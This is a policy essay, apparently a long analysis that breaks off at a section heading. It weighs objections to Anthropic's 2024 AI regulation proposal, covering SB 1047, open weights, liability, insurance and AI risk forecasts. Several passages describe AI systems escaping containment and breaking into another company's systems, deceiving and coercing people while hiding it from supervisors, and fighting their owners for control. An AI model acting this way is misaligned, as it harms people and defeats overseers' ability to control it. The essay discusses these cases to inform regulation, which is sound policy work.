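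Kahn took Amodei's side. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, even though big chains find it easier to comply. He also noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is limited, because opening a restaurant is far cheaper than training a frontier model. Delay is also a more serious burden than paperwork, since a month's wait for approval could hurt a challenger with one product far more than a large company with ten. That complaint applies to what Anthropic proposed in 2026, but in October 2024 it had not called for developers to get approval before a release.

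Exemptions do not answer the complaint that the industry is writing its own rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business does not need to capture these regulations because it fathered them and already "has custody". Some on the left share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated and calls Trump a fool for saying it need not be, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a better objection to the October post than the one about cost. Anthropic offered its own policy as the prototype and wanted regulators to base their standards on the best current practice, which in 2024 meant that of a few large companies. Anthropic had already paid for much of what such a standard would require.

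### Regulating uses, models or companies

Many opponents of SB 1047 would have accepted rules on how people use AI. Use-based regulation governs particular activities, such as deciding who gets a loan, or punishes people who do harm with the technology. Model-based regulation puts duties on developers of models above a technical threshold, such as SB 1047's 10²⁶ computing operations. Newsom leaned towards the use-based approach in his veto message, and in the month before it he had signed 17 bills on generative AI, including bills on deepfakes and watermarks.

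Anthropic replied in the October post that use-based regulation does not suit the way companies sell AI. Claude and ChatGPT are fully general products, which can summarise a document, write code or, in principle, help with a catastrophic attack, so a legislator would have to anticipate every use. Anthropic conceded that regulating by use might make more sense for business software built on a model, but said that most such software lets users talk to the model in some way, which in principle gives them access to all its abilities. Finally, it argued that the base model is the easiest thing for a government to track, because training one takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

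Computers are general products too, though. People can use them to do their accounts or break into a power station, and governments let anyone buy one and prosecute the break-in. The essayist Rohit Krishnan argued along these lines in his newsletter, Strange Loop Canon, on the day of the veto. He wrote that a model that can rewrite a 240,000-line program will necessarily be able to do a lot of damage, just as building computers and a power grid made it possible to hack the grid, and that the benefits matter. He distinguished between a model that improves itself until it kills everyone, an AI agent that causes devastation on its own, and a person who uses a model to do something horrible. He saw no evidence for the first two. He wanted the law to deal with the malicious person, as it does for other technologies, and to demand proof of safety where the stakes are high, such as when someone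 uses AI to design a nuclear reactor.

Krishnan's comparison shows that generality alone does not make Anthropic's case. Anthropic also needs the argument from its July letter that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, while a laptop maker cannot do the same with a laptop. And the harm must be one that punishment cannot deter or repair. Both conditions plausibly hold for biological weapons. They hold much less well for fraud or deepfakes, where a court can still do some good afterwards, but Anthropic had left those out of its proposal.

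In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan criticize both approaches and suggest regulating the companies instead. Ball, a policy analyst, co-wrote the paper before joining the Trump White House, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

One example of use-based regulation is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses can therefore burden far more people than rules on models. They also come too late for some risks.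 If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to detect this and may be the ones it deceives.

The weakness of model-based rules is the technical threshold that decides which models they cover. SB 1047's threshold made sense if a model's abilities depended mainly on the computation used to train it. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, weakened that assumption because they gave better answers when given more time to work on a question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training computation is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the generation of artificial training data, and two states could decide differently about the same model.

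A law could instead apply to developers whose models have dangerous abilities, which is closer to how the RSP works. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would give developers an incentive not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. That incentive would exist if a legislature copied Anthropic's capability thresholds to decide which developers the law covers, but requiring every large developer to run the tests would mostly remove it.

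Under their alternative, the law would apply to companies based on their own characteristics, for example spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. The law could then cover conduct that has little to do with any single model, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or vets its staff for saboteurs. It could also require regular reports on dangerous abilities in anything the company was training or running, without having to define a "new" model. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely in this way. A developer might try to spread its spending over several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating such subsidiaries as one company.

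The proposal would work less well if dangerous abilities spread, because a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss a small company whose model is well behind the frontier but could still help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer beyond investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

Anthropic's October 2024 proposal was already partly entity-based, because it asked each developer for a safety policy describing how the company behaves. It also called for published evaluations, which would follow each new generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan are clearer about who would be exempt, but they leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear power stations. Ball took a firmer position in June 2026, when he and Ben Buchanan, who had advised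 President Biden on AI, asked Congress to mandate independent audits of developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, called that request regulatory capture as well.

### Open-weight models

Researchers and small companies value open-weight models because anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and retrain them for their own purposes. That openness could make it hard for developers to comply with a law based on the RSP, because many of the RSP's safeguards assume that the developer still controls the model and can watch for misuse, fix jailbreaks and, if all else fails, withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies already in circulation. A law might therefore make it impossible to publish a capable model's weights, even if it never mentioned open weights.

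In the October post, Anthropic answered that rules should follow "empirically measured risks" and neither favour nor disfavour open weights. If uniform tests showed that open-weight models posed greater or lesser risks, the law could treat them accordingly. The law should also encourage developers to address any risks specific to these models, such as the ease of retraining them on new data.

This is fair as a principle, but it does not resolve a hard case. Two equally capable models might both be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and both might be trained to refuse. The closed model may pass a test of its safeguards because outsiders can reach it only through the developer's filters, while the open one may fail because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic did not say what should happen to the open model if its developer knew of no remedy. If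 the developer may not publish it, a neutrally worded rule limits how capable open-weight models can become.

This dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restrictions, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of "distillation", or training their models on the outputs of stronger ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which noted how much of the internet runs on open-source software and urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights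 letter* reported that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed within days. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories' main economic argument was that open weights create competition and keep the gains from AI out of "a few hands". According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups and other Silicon Valley members, said a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies".

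Amodei responded on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open-weights models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists. It would protect American AI companies from competition, but he said that had never been his goal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as stricter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation.

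He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In The AI Wire's *Anthropic CEO Rejects Open-Weights Ban, Pushes Alternative Controls* (2026), he gave biology as a counterexample, since a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years. He thought testing should settle such questions. His position adds a legal duty to that of the October post but has the same gap.

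Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accuses Anthropic in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. He considers distillation a form of learning, not theft, and finds Anthropic's complaint about it hypocritical because the company trained on a library of pirated books. He also expects much future software to be built on open-weight models, just as much of the internet runs on Linux. If the United States restricts them, he thinks developers everywhere will build on Chinese ones.

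Foreign releases are a problem for any national law on open weights. An American testing requirement can stop an American company from publishing a model, but a Chinese company can publish a similar one the next day, and a criminal can download it. The risk would be nearly the same, and the American company would have lost its market. Amodei acknowledged that testing would need China's cooperation, and he was cautiously hopeful of getting some on biological weapons. The objection is weaker against a law that only requires disclosure, since a developer can publish its safety policy and test results and still publish its weights.

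### Rules ahead of the evidence

Even critics who trusted Anthropic's motives could doubt that anyone in 2024 knew enough to write a good law. Krishnan thought that regulating before any harm had occurred required believing both that people could predict what larger models would do, with something like the rigour and detail of climate science, and that AI companies were hiding dangerous abilities or flaws, as tobacco companies had hidden what they knew. He did not think the evidence supported either belief. Supporters of SB 1047 had told him that it was a light bill on which legislators could build, but he did not consider this a reason to pass it before its benefits were clear. He thought government should study the technology and add no overseers or agencies "until you know what to do with them".

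Anthropic agreed with much of this. In the October post, it called the science of AI risk evaluation "nascent" and gave this as its reason for wanting flexible tests. Amodei went further in June 2026, writing that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 had run a high risk of being ineffective. He cited the argument, which he associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

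Krishnan's argument rests on the first half of that dilemma, the risk of regulating in ignorance, while Anthropic's rests on the second, the risk of regulating too late. They disagree about whether a disclosure law requires the knowledge that nobody had. Legislators must know that a safeguard works before they prescribe it, but to require companies to publish their test results, they need to know only that the results would be useful. For Ball and Ramakrishnan, perhaps the chief task of frontier regulation for now is to help the public and policymakers find out how large the risks are. Krishnan wanted much the same knowledge, but he proposed to get it through government study, and in 2024 many of the relevant results were inside the companies. His second condition is also difficult to check without disclosure, because nobody can tell whether a company is hiding a dangerous ability if it is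 free to keep its tests to itself.

The case for waiting depends on legislators being able to act calmly later, which Anthropic doubted. A year after the October post, Clark gave the nuclear industry as an example of hasty rules, telling his critics that it had ended up with a "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach". The example is awkward because the US government had been licensing reactors since the 1950s, and that early start did not prevent the tightening that followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

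Part of Krishnan's case is now out of date. In September 2024 he thought models were very far from being able to carry out something like a major hack on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the research environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kahn reported. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced stricter test environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Few legislators in 2024 could have named those measures in a statute, which supports Krishnan's and Anthropic's warnings about the danger of prescribing safeguards too early.

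## The case that the proposal asks too little

Other critics thought the proposal was too weak for the danger it described. Many of them were as worried about catastrophic AI risk as Anthropic was and had wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the eighteen months

In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic cautiously favoured SB 1047 and called its demands "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Yet it did not ask him to sign the bill, and ten weeks later it told governments that they had eighteen months to act. A company that believed this had good reason to push for SB 1047, because the bill's audits would have begun in 2026, while any new bill still had to be drafted and passed.

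Anthropic answered in the October post that the bill was imperfect and lacked broad support. In its July letter, it had blamed most of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety, and had promised its support only if the legislature made every change Anthropic asked for. In 2026, Amodei attributed his "mixed feelings" about the bill to his worry about rigid lists of requirements. A more political defence is that Anthropic was trying to weaken a strong bill because it could not become law as written.

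That defence is less convincing because the weaker bill passed the legislature, leaving only Newsom to persuade. His stated objections concerned which models the bill covered, and Anthropic's remaining requests would not have addressed them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, so unqualified support from another leading developer might have helped more than further amendments, though it might also have made no difference.

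Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, was harsher about the July letter. He said Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe, and he compared this to barring the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials.

Some people in AI safety were already criticizing Anthropic's public communications by June 2024, before the letter. They objected that its spokespeople warned about overregulation and that it had joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed SB 1047. They wanted the company to speak plainly about the race between developers and about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and to prepare governments to step in quickly in an emergency. They thought Amodei had done better in July 2023, when he told a Senate committee that models should have to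 meet certain standards before release.

Anthropic could reply that few companies tell a legislature in writing, as it did, that companies like them lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk. The October post was also more urgent in tone than either letter, but it still gave a lot of space to the danger of burdensome rules.

### When the company cannot pay

Some critics preferred to make developers liable for the harm their models cause. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of his AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan (2024) suggested that regulation is most attractive when the state knows what developers should do and the developers don't. If everyone is about equally ignorant, he thought, liability may make more sense. His guest Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said the main advantage of liability is that nobody in government has to know how to make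 a model safe. Anthropic gave the same ignorance about safeguards as its reason for a light law, but here it is a reason for a much heavier one.

Ordinary liability, however, can give a company too little incentive to take precautions when the damage could exceed what the company owns. Suppose that Brook, the developer with the one-page safety policy, is worth $20 billion. Its new model has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard costing $300 million would halve that chance.

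| | Society as a whole | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Saving | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $300 million | $300 million |

The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Brook cannot lose more than $20 billion however much damage it does, so it would pay $300 million to reduce its own expected loss by $20 million. If it cares only about money, it will leave the safeguard out, even though the benefit to society is over three times what the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to sue.

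This gap matters a great deal if most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic's July scheme did not close the gap, because it applied only after an actual catastrophe, not after a smaller accident that could easily have become one.

### Damages for near misses

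Weil wants courts to concentrate on those smaller accidents. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the same risk as Brook's. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the harm suffered.

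If Brook expected such a case, the safeguard would become a good investment. Spending $300 million on it would halve the risk and therefore the punitive damages, saving Brook $1 billion.

This calculation works only if a near miss is almost certain. If the chance of one were 1 in 10, Brook would expect to pay only $200 million in punitive damages, and a court would have to award $20 billion to restore the full incentive. At 1 in 100, the award would have to be $200 billion, and Brook would again be unable to pay. Weil acknowledged to Filan that the scheme depends on a high probability that a dangerous system will cause a lesser accident first, though the threat can work as long as companies expect such accidents. A system that is good at hiding its aims might give no warning. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe any less likely.

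The scheme would require major changes from courts. Weil would hold developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who blast with dynamite, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He thinks judges could extend that rule to some AI systems without stretching it much, but he does not expect them to do it unprompted. Punitive damages would be harder, because American courts generally require malice or recklessness and are wary of awards that are a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. He thinks judges are unlikely to change these limits themselves, so he looks to legislatures.

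Juries would then have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, and each side's experts would offer very different figures. Weil thinks the errors would be tolerable as long as the estimates were not consistently too high or too low. He also points out that a regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, before a failure has provided any evidence about the system.

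The economist Robin Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, would give juries a formula instead. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, and that the penalty should rise with the closeness of the miss. His formula is

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages owed, H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers for policymakers to choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm. Among them are that the system was improving itself, deceived people intentionally, stole property or fought its owners for control. If M is $10 million and F is 3, an accident that does $10 million of harm costs the developer $180 million when two conditions apply and about $14.6 billion when six do.

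Hanson is less worried about foom than many others and offered the formula as a compromise, since it would cost little if such accidents never happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who argue that AI will probably kill everyone, thought it might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed arbitrary because it gives all eight conditions equal weight, although deceiving people and stealing property may be very different signs of danger. Juries would also still have to decide what counts as "self-improving". But he thought a legislature could reasonably write a better formula into law.

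### Compulsory insurance

Both men would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would show that a company could pay and would involve an insurer with a financial reason to be cautious. This is useful against developers who sincerely believe their models are harmless. Anthropic's July scheme left them free to take no precautions, but under Weil's they could not release a model unless they convinced an insurer to cover it or persuaded their investors to set aside enough money for the risk.

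Insurers could not provide close to $1 trillion of cover. Weil put the largest existing policies at around $10 billion, which Filan reckoned would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators place on a life. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that even a company with several policies could not get more than $20 billion of cover, and that the entire surplus behind American property and casualty insurance is about $1.1 trillion. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes at issue. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as withdrawing from AI risk, and notes that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of whether something is insurable.

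Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, went on to ask which developers could pay a $20 billion judgment. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to by raising money from investors. Trout had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to find that others mattered more. Developers are racing for market share, their competitors benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and their founders tend to be overconfident. He thinks an insurer could counter these pressures if the law made the leading developers buy catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, ideally one they jointly owned. Trout (2024) had earlier proposed a compulsory disaster insurance programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training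 run, based on its risk.

Trout's finding weakens the case for using insurance to address the problem of judgment-proof companies, but only for losses that insurers could cover. A $1 trillion loss would put most developers in Brook's position. Insurance also gives a company little reason to be careful if nobody can sue it, which is why Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance would probably not work without liability.

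Anthropic had not ruled any of this out, but the liability it proposed in July depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". Weil objects that this standard only pushes companies to adopt well-established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards them for inventing better ones. California's legislature later moved further from liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53, unlike its predecessor, does not focus on making companies pay for harm, and that it limits financial penalties to $1 million.

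### Slowing development

Some safety advocates wanted the law to slow AI down directly. They believed AI was already advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe, and they judged a policy by how much it slowed progress and how much easier it made slowing progress further. They had in mind tools such as taxes on AI chips, moratoriums on new data centres, heavy liability and extensive audits. Not all of them thought a sudden halt was feasible, but gradual restrictions could eventually amount to a pause.

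These advocates also thought the AI safety field had spent 2024 and 2025 badly, putting much of its effort into evaluations and into getting companies to adopt if-then commitments, in the hope that governments would build on them. Meanwhile, too few people were telling legislators directly that superintelligence might kill everyone. In the advocates' experience, policymakers who engaged seriously with this idea usually concluded that nobody should build superintelligence. They added that the years of work on if-then commitments had not produced a usable bill, because nobody had worked out how a law could turn an evaluation result into a legal duty.

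Defenders of that work reply that attempts to slow AI have had little success anywhere, while company policies, SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now include testing, safeguards and disclosure. They also doubt that so much effort was diverted, since the RSP gave structure to a lot of safety research that Anthropic would have done anyway.

The comparison counts less against either side than it appears to. If few people asked legislators to slow AI down, it is unsurprising that few tried. Senator Bernie Sanders and some other members of Congress have since supported a data-centre moratorium, partly for environmental reasons. That suggests some politicians were open to restrictions, but not that a campaign about extinction would have persuaded them in 2024.

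Amodei said in 2026 that it had been hard to move most policymakers and companies from a laissez-faire position while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. Anthropic and other safety advocates had therefore pursued transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible", he wrote. Advocates of slowing AI development would answer that Anthropic was unusually well placed to change what was possible, because it had access to Washington and knew about unreleased models.

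### Approval before release

A transparency mandate leaves the decision to release a model with its developer, while a requirement for approval before release gives that decision, or at least a veto over it, to someone else.

| | Transparency mandate | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| Brook's duty | Publish its policy and test results | Submit the model for testing and wait for a decision |
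| If the results are alarming | Brook may still release the model | The government can stop it |
| What officials must know | Which information is worth publishing | How much risk is acceptable, and whether the tests measure it |
| The costliest mistake | A dangerous model reaches the public | A safe and useful model does not |

The argument for approval holds even if Brook is honest. Suppose Brook truthfully reports that its model gives science students a great deal of help with a dangerous pathogen, then releases the model because its policy allows this. Brook has met every duty to disclose, and the public knows about the danger, but nobody has the power to prevent it. Anthropic's second requirement, incentives for effective policies, might have prevented the release, but only in its stricter versions.

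Anthropic worries that the state might prescribe the wrong safeguards. Tegmark's comparison with the FDA suggests an answer, since regulators can require proof that a drug is safe without telling the manufacturer how to design it. The comparison is imperfect because a clinical trial gives a drug to the kind of patients who will later take it, while an AI model will face attackers who try things its testers did not. A regulator with poor tests could certify a dangerous model as safe.

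Weil shares some of Anthropic's distrust of officials. He told Filan he would rather the government not make a yes-or-no decision about each model. He would have a regulator estimate the worst harm a model could do and require that much insurance, so a developer could release the model only if an insurer was willing to sell the policy. This is still a form of approval before release, but the decision would fall to a private company.

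By June 2026, Amodei had also come to support requiring approval for frontier models. "It is time to go beyond transparency", he wrote, and proposed treating the models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Outside testers would examine each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could be officials or private organisations authorised by the government, and the law would include safeguards against political favouritism.

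He attributed the change to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was unclear, he wrote, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that frontier models pose a real threat to cybersecurity. This is a coherent reason for waiting, but in his 2023 testimony he had wanted models to meet standards before release, without any such evidence. He also wrote that Congress can take several years to act and that the first official responses were at least a year behind the technology. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts drafting an approval law will probably pass it too late. In October 2024, Anthropic had made the same argument for acting early, but applied it to a weaker law.

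### Harms that have already arrived

Some critics who wanted more from the law wanted it to address harms that AI was already causing. The House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to Wiener in August 2024 that supported some provisions of SB 1047 but criticised the bill for concentrating on hypothetical catastrophes and neglecting existing harms such as deepfakes. The same objection applies to the October post, which proposed nothing on deepfakes or on the risks AI poses to children. Legislators have limited time, and a company that directs their attention to future bioweapons may draw it away from damage its industry is doing now.

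Anthropic anticipated the question and answered that the post was not meant to cover every safety problem. For nearer-term harms, it pointed to its work on election integrity and to a child safety initiative with Thorn, a non-profit that combats child sexual abuse.

The narrow scope is defensible, because people can make deepfakes with small, cheap models that a law on frontier developers would not cover. Separate legislation on deepfakes makes sense, and Newsom had just signed several such bills. The rest of Anthropic's answer is weaker, because the company offered voluntary programmes for harms that were already happening while arguing in the same post that voluntary policies would not be enough for harms that had yet to occur.

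## Was the eighteen-month window a sound estimate?

The deadline Anthropic set in the October post expired on 30 April 2026. It was about right for cyberattacks. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. The deadline looks early for biological weapons, because in the largest public laboratory trial so far, beginners who had AI models were no more likely to finish making a virus than beginners who had only the internet.

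### The forecasts behind the deadline

Anthropic wrote that "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". Such a window can close because dangerous models arrive, because laws started late take too long to pass, or because politicians lose interest. Nearly all the evidence in the post was about the arrival of dangerous models. Anthropic said only that Congress would probably be too slow when it came to lawmaking, and it did not discuss whether politicians would stay interested.

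Anthropic had been forecasting dangerous models since July 2023, when its chief executive testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would supply all of them within two to three years if developers put no safeguards in place.

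| Date | What Anthropic said | Period this implies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models may be able to fill in every missing step towards a biological attack in two to three years, without safeguards | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| August 2024 | Serious misuse is possible in as little as one to three years | August 2025 to August 2027 |
| October 2024 | Governments should act within eighteen months | By 30 April 2026 |

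Amodei called the 2023 forecast a straightforward extrapolation. By his figures, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplying these rates gives roughly a six- to twentyfold increase each year. That was a good reason to expect much better models by 2026, but a weaker reason to expect one particular skill by then, as Amodei acknowledged at the UK summit a few months later.

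The forecast also assumed that there would be no safeguards. Developers have since added many, so the forecast could be correct even if nobody ever uses AI in a biological attack. Testing it requires measuring what people can do with a model whose safeguards are switched off.

The forecast in Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom is even harder to test. "As little as 1-3 years" describes how early the danger might come, so a later arrival would not contradict it.

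The October post set governments a deadline of eighteen months but did not explain how Anthropic chose the figure. It recalled the company's earlier warning of two to three years and said the risks were now "substantially closer", as they would be a year into any forecast that was on course. The deadline fell nine months after the earliest date in the 2023 forecast and eight months after the earliest in the August letter. If Anthropic was planning for those early dates, it should have asked governments to move faster, especially as a law passed on the last day would still need time to take effect. Eighteen months was probably a compromise between how soon Anthropic expected the danger and how fast legislatures work.

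### What the test scores showed

Anthropic's main evidence on cyber risk was SWE-bench, a test in which a model must fix real faults in open-source software. Claude 2 solved 1.96 per cent of the problems in October 2023. Devin, a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, solved 13.5 per cent in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49 per cent in October 2024.

These figures come from different sets of problems. Claude 2 was tested on the full original set of 2,294, and Devin on a random quarter of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that OpenAI published in August 2024 after programmers had removed problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33 per cent of the new set, against 16 per cent of the original, so part of the jump from 13.5 to 49 per cent came from an easier test. The later two systems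 could also run code and try again, while Claude 2 had to write each fix in one go.

The trend was still real. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 95.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified (van Weelie, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). On this one benchmark, the best Claude model's failure rate fell from 51 to 5 per cent in twenty months.

For CBRN risk, Anthropic cited GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. The best score on its hardest section rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 59.4 per cent in June 2024 and 77.3 per cent that September. Human experts scored 81.2 per cent. Within two months of the post, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had passed the experts with a score of 87.7 per cent. Anthropic also quoted the UK AI Safety Institute, which had tested models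 from several companies. The institute concluded that people could use the models to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that several models answered science questions about as well as people with PhDs.

Anthropic was right that models were improving quickly, but none of these results measures uplift, because a benchmark tests a model alone, not a person using it. A model with a high score may provide little uplift if the user could have found the same answers online, or if the hard part of the task is manual work in a laboratory. A benchmark can also understate uplift, because a person may get more from hours of conversation with a model than from a single answer. In its post, Anthropic described uplift as still "relatively small" even though the best model was within four points of the experts on GPQA.

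### Biology at a desk and in a laboratory

Two research groups published direct measurements of uplift in February 2026. Both used models available in mid-2025, the start of the period in Amodei's 2023 forecast.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use frontier models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the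 help the models could give. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do biology in a real laboratory. All 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

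The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose from the inventory, which included some useless ones. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Together these tasks model "reverse genetics", in which a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

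| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The group with models did get further, with a higher share of people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

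Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. A fourfold benefit like that found by Zhang and colleagues at the computer is therefore unlikely in the laboratory, but a doubling is possible. All the evidence on biology in the October post was about knowledge, where models help most.

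The trial is also limited evidence about the danger Anthropic had in mind. The CBRN threshold in its RSP assumed that a person had money and up to a year, and someone who gets stuck less often might succeed in a year even if eight weeks was too short. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The trial is fairly good evidence that models could not fill in every missing step for a novice at the start of Amodei's forecast period, but it cannot show whether they could by the end.

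In June 2026, a month before the three years in his Senate forecast were up, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity. His wording suggests that the danger he had stressed most to the Senate had still not arrived.

### The grey zone

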